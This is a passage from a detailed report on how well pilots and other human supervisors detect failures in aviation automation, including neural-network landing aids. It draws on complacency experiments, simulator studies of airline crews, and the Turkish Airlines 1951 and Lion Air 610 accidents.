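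Fatigue affected both groups. Every student found the early pair. All nine misses came in the last half hour, when a quarter of the students with the aid and a fifth of those without it missed the late pair. Average boredom rose from about 3 to 6 on a nine-point scale. But nobody missed the more obvious events, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and students found these as quickly at the end as at the beginning.

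### A single failure in a reliable system

In the 1992 experiment, the software missed at least 12 malfunctions an hour. Aircraft automation fails far less often, so later researchers reduced the number of failures to one. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), one group performed all three simulated flight tasks, another only watched the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

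People with all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had no automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late, but people with the simple watching task did worse toward the end, although they too had nothing else to do. Removing a supervisor's other duties may therefore not keep detection high if the remaining task is too monotonous.

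Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation with more realistic reliability. In two studies, participants performed a manual flight task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and were also tested on whether they would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the displays required more thought.

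Here, a pilot's experience, usually an advantage, meant more hours in which the automation had worked. Trust rose with reliability while monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), which appears to describe the same research, also reports that people with more trust and confidence in automation, by their own account, were poorer monitors overall. This correlation does not show that lowering someone's trust would improve their monitoring.

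These results seem to conflict with the 1992 finding that the level of reliability made no difference, but the different ranges of reliability tested may explain this. Software that misses two or seven of every 16 malfunctions is plainly unreliable, and a participant learns this within minutes. With a system that almost never fails, a person may work for hours without seeing any reason to check it. Parasuraman and colleagues had suggested in 1992 that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if the automation were 99 to 100 percent reliable.

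### Handing over more of the work

In experiments that Gawron reviews, Kessel and Wickens asked people to follow a moving target with a joystick, or to watch an automatic system do it, and to pull a trigger when the behavior of the controls changed. People noticed the change sooner and more accurately when they steered. The researchers suspected that this was because people who steered could feel the response through the stick as well as see it, but people did just as well with a stick that offered no resistance.

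In other studies, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while they watched, and a second steering task made them worse while they steered. Noticing a failure takes thought even when a supervisor's hands are free, so conversation or calculation can interfere with it. Some studies of pilots found the opposite overall, that pilots detected failures better under automatic control. Gawron favors Rouse's explanation that steering helps when it provides useful clues and leaves enough attention to use them.

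Automation can also take over different amounts of a job, from just gathering and analyzing information to choosing an action and carrying it out as well. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation improves performance and −1 if every increase makes it worse.

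More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation +0.51, across 16 experiments). It tended to worsen performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (average correlation −0.34, across nine experiments), although four of those nine experiments showed no harm. People's awareness of what was happening also tended to decline with more automation (average correlation −0.29).

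The contrast was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses or carries out actions. The averages were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers therefore recommended keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever manual recovery matters. But the −0.90 average comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The runway-alignment system would belong to the second, less favorable type of automation, since its computer chooses the steering correction.

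In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes, then returned it to manual control, and found no lasting loss of performance. But the participants knew when they would get the task back, whereas a crew facing a silent failure must first notice that something is wrong.

People supervising automation can have trouble diagnosing problems as well as detecting them. Gawron describes two experiments by Kerstholt and Passenier in which students of maritime studies supervised the systems of a simulated ship. When some alarms were false, students checked the automated systems more often but took longer to solve problems, partly because they dealt with them one at a time. In the second experiment, students who received a finished diagnosis from the computer took more incorrect actions than those who had to enter readings before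 receiving the same advice. After the researchers removed both aids, the students who had entered readings also worked in a more structured way.

### A gradual loss of reliability

The failures described so far were separate events, each with a correct response. A neural network can also become somewhat less accurate without failing completely, in which case no single error proves a change. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how large such a change must be before people report it.

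Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In at least 60 training trials, they learned how reliable the aid was, either 75 or 90 percent. During the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had dropped for good. Each person completed 12 scenarios, one for each combination of initial reliability, size of the drop (including none), and type of error (missed scratches or false alarms).

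Tan and colleagues then fitted a curve that gives the probability that a person has pressed the button by a certain trial. The calculation has two steps:

log-odds = intercept + slope × loss in percentage points

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For an aid that starts at 90 percent, the intercept at trial 100 is −2.359 and the slope is 0.514. With a 5-point loss, the log-odds are −2.359 + 0.514 × 5 = 0.211, which gives a probability of 0.55. With no loss, the probability is 0.09, which is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the results of the same calculation for a typical participant at each stage.

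| Trials so far | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

A 10-point drop in the aid's accuracy doubles its error rate, from 10 to 20 percent. But only about one in seven typical participants would have reported the drop after 20 trials, and one in 17 would still not have reported it after 100.

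Tan and colleagues summarize each curve by a threshold, the loss at which the probability of a report reaches 50 percent. The log-odds are zero at that point, so the threshold at trial 100 is 2.359 ÷ 0.514, or about 4.6 points. The threshold at trial 20 is 15.7 points, but this is an extrapolation because no participant experienced a loss of more than 10. The 50 percent criterion is a convention for comparing curves. A supervisor misses half of the losses of threshold size, which would be far too many for a safety argument.

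For an aid that started at 75 percent, the threshold at trial 100 was only 2.5 points, but the typical participant also had a 31 percent chance of reporting a failure when nothing had changed. A lower threshold therefore does not necessarily mean better judgment. People who started with the better aid needed more evidence before reporting a failure and made fewer false reports. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first few errors as chance.

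Those errors could often have been due to chance. If errors occur at random, an aid that is 90 percent reliable makes an average of two in 20 trials, and four after its reliability drops by 10 points. An observer with perfect memory who reported a failure only after counting six errors in the first 20 trials would raise a false alarm about 1 percent of the time and catch about 20 percent of the real drops. Waiting for seven errors would reduce these figures to about 0.2 and 9 percent. The typical participant's false alarm rate of 0.6 percent and detection rate of 14 percent fall between the rates for these two thresholds.

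The comparison is similar at trial 100. An observer who required 15 errors before reporting a change would raise a false alarm in 7 percent of unchanged scenarios and catch 54 percent of the 5-point losses. The typical participant's rates were close to these, at 9 and 55 percent. This check is rough, because participants could press the button at any time and the experiment may have spaced the errors more evenly than the check assumes. But it suggests that participants were using most of the evidence they had and that trying harder would not have helped much. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarize an aid's recent performance. These would save people from counting errors but would not add to the information available in 20 trials.

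People also differed greatly in how readily they reported a failure. For a 5-point loss from 90 percent, the fitted model gives a probability of reporting by trial 100 of about 0.89 for a person one standard deviation readier to report than average, and about 0.16 for a person one standard deviation more cautious than average. With no loss, the readier person would still report a failure 39 percent of the time, and the cautious one about 1 percent. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Near-Perfect Automation* that designers should adapt such systems to the individual operator. Because people differ this much, a manufacturer's evidence about the average pilot would not establish what a particular crew would notice.

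### What carries over to aircraft

The participants had much more reason to expect failures than a crew does. In the inspection task, reliability fell in eight of every 12 scenarios, and even the single-failure experiment had one failure in a half-hour session. If a dangerous departure from the design conditions occurred once in 100,000 flight hours, nearly four in five pilots would never meet one in a career of 25,000 hours. Because such departures are rare, real crews are probably slower to notice them than the participants were, as the results for highly reliable automation also suggest.

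Other differences favor pilots, who have training, more at stake, and often a colleague beside them. Gawron reports that pilots who supervised the automated engine gauges also performed poorly, with a detection rate below 60 percent, compared with below 40 percent for other participants. This is some evidence that the weakness is not limited to novices.

Gawron concludes that people generally find obvious failures faster than subtle ones, and many real departures would be more obvious than a loss of a few percentage points. If the afternoon-trained runway network steered at night, the aircraft might visibly drift within seconds, so a pilot would not need to count its errors over 100 trials. For sudden departures like this, the three-task experiments are a better guide than the inspection task, because the sign is visible to anyone who looks but may last only about ten seconds.

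The inspection task is closer to a slow decline over many flights, as might happen if airports gradually changed their runway markings and a network trained on the old ones became less accurate. Aircraft systems are so reliable that one crew would have almost no chance of noticing this. Suppose the rate of noticeable steering errors rose from one in 10,000 landings to one in 1,000. A pilot who made 300 landings a year would see an error about every three years instead of every 33, and could reasonably regard the first as bad luck. An airline with 100,000 landings a year would go from 10 errors to 100, so whoever collects the whole fleet's records is better placed to detect the decline, provided that crews report the errors they see.

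None of the experiments can show whether a crew would meet a standard as strict as one miss in 10,000. All 20 of Thackray and Touchstone's aided students found the early pair, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 14 percent. The experiments do show that people who knew an aid was fallible, and whose job was to back it up, often missed a large share of its failures. A manufacturer that assumes nearly perfect supervision would therefore need evidence from crews doing the actual task alongside their other duties.

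Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They consider the selection of studies in the 2014 meta-analysis reasonable, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They would rather study complex systems directly, which in aviation means studying professional crews in realistic simulators and on ordinary flights.

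## Airline pilots in simulators and on ordinary flights

Most volunteers in the laboratory experiments were not professional pilots, so their results may be a poor guide to airline crews. Airline pilots practice handling failures, have thousands of hours of experience, and know their instruments well. To test how much this training and experience helps, researchers have given working pilots problems in airliner simulators without the usual warnings. In the most direct of these tests, pilots noticed almost every failure, but many did not work out what was wrong or prevent its consequences.

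### Instrument failures without an alert

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The 747-400 has a computer that monitors the instruments and displays a message when one fails. The researchers disabled these messages without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults, one at a time. The pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the pilot's own heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and a blockage in the air-pressure system made every airspeed reading wrong.

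The pilot in the other seat was working with the researchers and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. The participant therefore had to notice any problem without help.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude |
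| Wrong heading | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults, a much better result than in most of the laboratory experiments. But they diagnosed only 37, and in 33 cases the aircraft strayed from its assigned path or came close to a stall. Their monitoring therefore looks excellent or poor depending on whether it is judged by detection alone or by consequences alone.

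When the altimeter lagged, the correct altitude was still shown elsewhere in the cockpit. The flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, also did not match the false reading. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did. A correct instrument is therefore not enough if the pilot checks it too late or doesn't know which one to believe. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 also crashed, in 2009, after one altimeter gave a false reading while another was correct.

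The false airspeed was harder, because all the airspeed indicators showed the same wrong speed. The runway-alignment system has the same weakness, since its three cameras can all be wrong at once in the dark. Fifteen pilots checked the other instruments, but none gave a reliable airspeed. A pilot can still judge speed roughly from the angle of the nose and the engine thrust, and the aircraft shakes the control column to warn that it is near a stall. At the first such warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before resolving the problem, while the others had between four and 13.

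The detection figures may overstate how well the pilots noticed problems. Straying 300 feet from the assigned altitude set off an alert, and the shaking column was itself a warning. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as noticing if the pilot said that something was wrong, but they did not report how long this took, so some pilots may have spoken up only after one of these warnings. A neural network that is slightly wrong about the runway's position might not set off any of them.

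However, the pilots in the experiment had no helpful colleague, who might have read out the correct altitude. They also received no alerts for failures that their aircraft would normally report. They may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that the instrument was working, which would be sensible on an ordinary flight.

Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. However, with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

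The sample is also too small to show that pilots would meet a strict safety standard. One miss in 48 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 10 percent, but the runway example required crews to miss no more than one dangerous departure in 10,000.

### Looking without understanding

An autopilot can work as designed and still surprise the pilots. It has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate, and it sometimes switches modes by itself. Short labels on the main display show which modes are active. A pilot who misses or misunderstands a change will be wrong about what the aircraft is about to do.

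In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2007, 20 experienced 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulator scenario with several difficult automation events. They paid much more attention to basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than to the automation's settings, and they often failed to notice automatic mode changes. In other cases, they looked at the label for the new mode but did not understand how the mode would affect the aircraft's behavior.

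A brighter label or a sound may help a pilot who did not look, but a pilot who read the label and misunderstood it needs a clearer message or better knowledge of the system. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites earlier research, including the 2007 experiment, as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it. The paper adds that pilots can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. It recommends combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots report and how they move the controls.

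*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a review for NASA, describes monitoring as "sense-making, not scanning". On this view, pilots use their understanding of the situation to decide what to look at and what a reading means. Teaching them to scan the instruments in a set order would not give them that understanding.

This matters even more for a neural network than for a conventional autopilot, whose modes a pilot can learn from a manual. Nobody could have taught pilots that the aircraft's own shadow would mislead the TaxiNet runway network until researchers discovered the problem.

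### Acting on a false message

Automation can also mislead a pilot by reporting a problem that does not exist. A *commission error* is following an automated instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, measured both commission and omission errors in 80 students who steered a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that signaled when to act. It failed to report six of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

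Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. As in the three-task experiments, overall results can be good even when supervision is poor.

The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the researchers had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. Excessive trust does not explain this very well, because the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 percent, below its actual 94 percent.

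Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, looked for the same errors in professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. These pilots also missed events that the automation did not report. In a scenario that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes as a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, they received a false engine-fire message. They could have used five other indicators to check whether the fire was real, but pilots relied on the message and shut down the engine.

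A pilot with little time can have good reason to act on a doubtful fire warning, because shutting down one engine on a false alarm is usually survivable and ignoring a real fire may not be. But a habit of acting on doubtful warnings would be dangerous if a faulty monitor prompted the crew to disconnect properly working automation at a difficult moment, or to trust a wrong reading over a correct one.

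Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them more careful, and found no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did better, but they may have differed from the others in other ways. The result gives little reason to think that a rule making the crew responsible for supervision will by itself make them supervise better.

### Familiar emergencies and unexpected ones

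Regulators require airline pilots to practice emergencies regularly, and pilots usually perform these drills well. Casner, Geven and Williams examined how well pilots handle an emergency that looks different from the drill. They tested 18 active pilots in a 747 simulator, first presenting emergencies as the pilots knew them from training. All 18 responded correctly every time.

The researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training exercises. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary of the study from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the pilots "frequently struggled or made critical errors". They already knew the correct actions, so their difficulty was largely in recognizing which emergency they were facing and staying calm enough to act. Geven, an airline pilot, said that these recognition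 skills "need to be learned".

Landman (2017) explains such difficulties using the concept of *frames*, the explanations that pilots use to make sense of what is happening. When events no longer fit a pilot's frame, the pilot has to find another, which takes effort and is harder under stress. A pilot who does not manage this may become confused or adopt a new explanation that is also wrong. Landman cites the experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams as evidence that pilots take longer to respond to unexpected events.

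The FAA's guidance for airliners allows a manufacturer to use a simulator to confirm that crews can handle a failure. But if the pilots know which failure is coming, a perfect result may show only that they can carry out the procedure, which is a problem when the test is meant to support a safety argument. Testers would learn more by hiding the failure in several hours of ordinary flying and varying how it first appears.

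More unpredictable and varied simulator training may help. Landman (2018) tested such training and concluded that it improved how well pilots applied their skills in unexpected situations. The groups did not differ significantly in how surprised they were or in how well they performed in the control tests, so the training seems to have helped pilots cope with surprise without making them less surprised.

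This is encouraging for unforeseen departures from the design conditions, because pilots can improve without rehearsing each one. But varied practice can only build on what pilots already know. Pilots can learn to consider many explanations for a stall warning because they know how stalls happen. They may have no comparable knowledge of what makes a neural network fail.

### Attention during routine monitoring

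In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had not come on and did not notice that the plane was descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by dividing the work in the cockpit. The *pilot flying* operates the controls, and the *pilot monitoring* watches for anything wrong and calls out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

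Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured how reliably pilots make these callouts. They used the same 16 pilots and simulator as in the instrument-failure experiment. While acting as pilot monitoring, each pilot had nine callouts to make over three flight segments, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. The pilots missed 35 of the 142 callouts that remained after recording errors, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine.

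Pilots missed callouts mainly because other duties interfered. They made 42 percent of the calls (11 of 26) when they were talking or operating equipment at the moment a callout was due, compared with 82 percent (93 of 113) when they were doing neither. These interruptions were part of the job, since the pilot monitoring also has to answer air traffic control and adjust aircraft systems. The gradual tiring that researchers often see in long laboratory watches was not the main cause, as pilots did about as well on the last callout of a segment as on the first.

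About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. In 36 percent of their answers, the pilots said they were thinking about something else. When the automation was flying the aircraft, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring both mostly watched it, but pilots reported thinking about something else 41 percent of the time as pilot monitoring and 21 percent as pilot flying. Casner and Schooler suggest that giving someone the role of monitor may itself make them feel less involved.

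Some of this daydreaming was harmless because pilots timed it well. On the approach to the airport, 84 percent of off-task thoughts came when no callout was due. Pilots who reported such thoughts after a callout had made 92 percent of their calls, compared with 70 percent for those who reported thinking about the flight. Earlier in the descent, there were fewer such breaks between callouts, with one pending about 69 percent of the time, and the pattern reversed. Pilots who reported off-task thoughts had made 68 percent of their calls, compared with 91 percent for the others.

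This skill will not help a pilot notice when an aircraft unexpectedly leaves the conditions it was designed for. Pilots know roughly when a callout is due, so they can return their attention to the altimeter in time, but they get no advance warning that a network is about to start misreading the runway.

An earlier experiment suggests that pilots' attention drifts most when everything seems to be going well. In *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), 18 pilots flew a simulated descent into New York's Kennedy airport and had to cross two points at assigned altitudes. The researchers asked each pilot eight times what they were thinking about. Pilots reported off-task thoughts 21 percent of the time when they were on track to meet an altitude target and 7 percent of the time when they were about to miss one. They reported such thoughts 25 percent of the time when nobody was operating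 the automation's controls and 2 percent of the time when somebody was.

More automation did not increase off-task thought, which accounted for 18 percent of answers with more automation and 21 percent with less. With more automation, pilots also spent more time thinking ahead about the flight, which is one of the benefits designers hope for. At both levels, pilots' minds wandered when the automation was working well. A silent failure looks, at least at first, like automation that is working well, so it tends to begin when pilots are paying the least attention. Casner and Schooler expect that pilots' minds wander even more on long, uneventful flights, because the pilots in the simulator had a demanding task and knew researchers were evaluating them.

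Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for human beings even in theory. But a safety argument only requires that people miss no more than a stated share of dangerous events, and adding a second pilot could considerably reduce the share missed. If two pilots each missed a quarter of these events and their lapses were independent, both would miss only one event in 16. Getting below one miss in 10,000 would take seven such pilots. The lapses of two pilots in one cockpit are also not independent, because the same radio call or puzzling light can distract both.

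A missed callout is also less serious than a missed failure. A pilot may know the altitude but forget to say it, and may react much more strongly to an aircraft doing something odd than to a routine event. The 25 percent figure shows that trained pilots often lapse in a duty that matters to safety, but not that they would overlook a quarter of all emergencies.

### What crews catch on ordinary flights

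These experiments could make pilots seem less capable than they are, because researchers chose difficult problems, removed alerts and told the other pilot not to help. Accident reports are also selective, because they describe crews who did not prevent the accident. Investigators rarely publish long reports about flights on which the captain noticed a doubtful reading, compared it with another instrument and landed normally.

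Evidence from ordinary flights helps correct this. In a *line operations safety audit*, trained observers ride in the cockpit of scheduled flights and record the problems that arise and how the crew handles them. They see crews routinely manage malfunctions, bad weather and changes of plan from air traffic control, some of which would become dangerous if nobody acted. An estimate of aviation risk that left out this work would undervalue pilots and make replacing them seem safer than it is.

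But a record of the problems that crews handle does not reveal what share of problems they notice. That requires a count of the ones they missed:

detection rate = departures caught ÷ (departures caught + departures missed)

Suppose an airline's records include 90 cases in which crews noticed that an aircraft was outside its design conditions, and 10 that crews missed and that led to reported incidents. If those were the only misses, the detection rate would be 90 percent. If crews also missed 900 harmless cases, the rate would be 9 percent. The airline's records would be the same either way, because harmless cases that nobody noticed would not be reported.

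Crews may often miss things without any harm resulting. In the simulator, pilots missed a quarter of their altitude callouts during routine descents, but on a real flight the automation would usually level the aircraft at the right height anyway. Similarly, a crew might use a landing system at night that was trained on daytime pictures, and it might happen to give a good enough position. The crew would have no reason to write a report, and they might even trust the system more afterwards, although it was outside the conditions it was designed for and the good result was partly luck.

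The malfunctions that observers record also differ from unforeseen departures from design conditions, because many come with a warning message, a checklist and previous training. The experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams suggests that pilots who handle familiar problems well won't necessarily do so with unfamiliar ones.

Watching more flights would not solve this quickly, because dangerous departures from design conditions should be rare. At one in 50,000 flights, the rate in the runway example, observers who rode on 10,000 flights would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing one. If they did see one and the crew caught it, that single success would provide almost no information about the detection rate. The observers might also fail to notice one, since they know no more than the crew about conditions the designers did not foresee.

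An airline could search its flight recordings for flights on which a system operated outside its listed limits, then check how many of those crews reported it. This would give a detection rate on ordinary flights for conditions such as darkness or an airfield below sea level. It would not work for conditions that nobody has listed, because the airline would not know what to search for.

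## Two airliner cases of a single false sensor: Turkish Airlines 1951 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accidents usually leave a detailed record, unlike harmless failures to notice a problem, because onboard recorders keep the instrument readings, control movements and crew's conversation. Investigators have used these records to reconstruct three crashes of Boeing 737s in which one false sensor reading misled an automatic system. In all three, the automation responded as designed to the reading it received. At Amsterdam in 2009, little drew the pilots' attention to the problem, and they noticed it too late. On the two 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, warnings began almost as soon as the aircraft left the ground, and the crews had to work out which of several symptoms mattered most.

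### A landing mode at 1,950 feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam on February 25, 2009. The accident killed four crew members and five passengers and injured 120 people, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

The autopilot was steering the aircraft down the approach while a separate system, the autothrottle, set the engine power. The autothrottle took its height from the left of two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with radio waves. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* reports that when the aircraft was at 1,950 feet, this altimeter wrongly read −8 feet, which indicated that the aircraft was at ground level.

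FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports that the false height reading triggered the autothrottle's "retard flare" mode, which normally brings the engines back to idle for touchdown once the aircraft is below 27 feet on an approach. The engines went to idle nearly 2,000 feet too early.

Meanwhile, the autopilot was still following the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path. As the aircraft slowed, its wings produced less lift, and the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the beam. The aircraft held its path while its speed fell toward a stall, where the wings can no longer hold it up. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the two systems as diverging.

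The autothrottle was designed on the assumption that its height reading would be correct, and here it was not. A reading of −8 feet is impossible in flight but close to normal on a runway, so a check that rejected only absurd values might have accepted it. Comparing it with the other radio altimeter's reading would have exposed the error.

### What the Turkish Airlines crew could see

The pilots got no explicit warning that the engines had gone to idle too early, but several signs were visible. The altimeter showed a negative height, the mode label on the display changed, the airspeed fell and the nose rose. None of these was hard to read for a pilot who looked and knew what to expect.

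The approach path made the most important sign, low engine power, look normal. The aircraft lined up with the runway later than usual, 5.5 nautical miles out, while still at 2,000 feet. A standard 3-degree path is only about 1,800 feet high at that distance, so the aircraft had to descend onto it from above, which pilots expect to do at low power. The Dutch investigators concluded that this maneuver "obscured" the mode change and its effects.

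Flying from 1,950 feet down to 500 feet on a 3-degree path at 140 knots takes about two minutes, and the steeper descent at the start would have shortened this. The crew could make good use of only the last part, after the aircraft had reached the path and slowed to its landing speed, because until then idle power was unremarkable. A rough calculation shows how quickly the speed falls from that point:

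loss of speed per second = g × (drag ÷ weight − sine of the descent angle)

If the drag with wheels and flaps down is about an eighth of the aircraft's weight, the aircraft slows by 9.8 × (0.125 − 0.052) = 0.7 meters per second, or 1.4 knots, every second. It would lose 30 knots in a little over 20 seconds, so a pilot who looked away from the airspeed for half a minute could miss most of the decline.

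Three qualified pilots were in a position to notice the false altimeter reading. The captain was also acting as instructor, the first officer was gaining experience on the route under supervision, and a safety pilot sat behind them only to observe. This crew was therefore better staffed than most to notice a problem. But the approach was running late and was not stable by 1,000 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Dutch investigators also criticized the crew for neglecting or dismissing signs that they should break off the landing. If the crew had broken it off because the approach was unstable, which is an ordinary reason to do so, they would probably have escaped without ever noticing the false altimeter reading.

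Published summaries differ on what alerted the pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*, they added power when the control column began to shake just below 500 feet, warning of a stall. *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* instead reports that nobody noticed the rising nose until a "PULL UP" warning sounded. In both accounts, an alarm alerted the pilots when the aircraft was already too low to recover.

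Albright (2016), a pilot who writes about accidents, argues that Boeing knew a faulty radio altimeter could trigger the landing mode in flight, but counted on the crew to notice because the cockpit had more than enough warnings to alert them. The fault was also familiar to the airline, whose mechanics dealt with radio altimeter complaints more often than any other kind. The altimeter on this aircraft had already malfunctioned twice without causing a crash.

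### How MCAS turned one false angle into repeated trim

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engines and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first MAX crash, states that MCAS also served a commercial purpose by making the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots qualified on the older model would need no simulator training.

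MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. This changes the aircraft's *trim*, its tendency to raise or lower its nose when the pilot applies no force to the controls. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, MCAS trimmed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one of the two angle-of-attack sensors showed too high an angle.

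Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later. This was reasonable if the angle really was too high, but with a sensor stuck at a false high value, the cycle could repeat indefinitely unless the pilots moved two cutout switches that disconnected the trim motor.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended the system to lower speeds. KNKT gives a rate of 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. At that rate, a full activation would have taken about two seconds under the original limit and about nine under the new one. The first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

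### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on the morning of October 29, 2018, with 189 people on board. During the takeoff run, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, but no display showed the difference. The stall warning on the captain's side started as the nose wheel left the runway. The table gives KNKT's account from that moment.

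| Minutes and seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column begins to shake |
| 0:09 | The first officer reports that the two airspeed readings disagree |
| 0:37 | The first officer reports that the two altitude readings disagree |
| 1:02 | The captain asks for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed |
| 1:58 | The flaps finish retracting, and a 10-second nose-down trim begins |
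| 4:42 | The first officer starts to read the checklist for unreliable airspeed |
| 4:52 | After almost two minutes with the flaps out again, MCAS resumes |
| 10:13 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 11:11 | The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute |

The captain asked what was wrong six seconds after the column began to shake, so the crew noticed a problem almost at once, but the problem they noticed was that their instruments disagreed. The false angle reading had caused this too, because the aircraft's computers also used it to calculate airspeed and altitude. By the time MCAS first moved the stabilizer, the pilots had spent two minutes on a different explanation.

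The available information made it hard for the pilots to find a better explanation. The shaking control column warned of a stall, yet the other instruments showed a fairly level aircraft flying fast. An "AOA DISAGREE" message would have pointed to the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing's certified design included this message on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for the next software update. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s might have taken the missing message as a sign that the sensors agreed.

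The checklist did not help much either. One step required pilots to compare their airspeed readings while the aircraft was stable and in trim, but MCAS kept it unstable and out of trim. Under that step, a reading also counted as unreliable only if it differed by more than 20 knots, but the pilots' readings differed by about 15.

The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed as an outside check, but neither answer could confirm the cockpit readings. The controller's altitude figure came from the aircraft's own transmissions, and the radar speed was speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed. After the crew reported a flight control problem, controllers gave them eight heading changes because the pilots had not declared an emergency.

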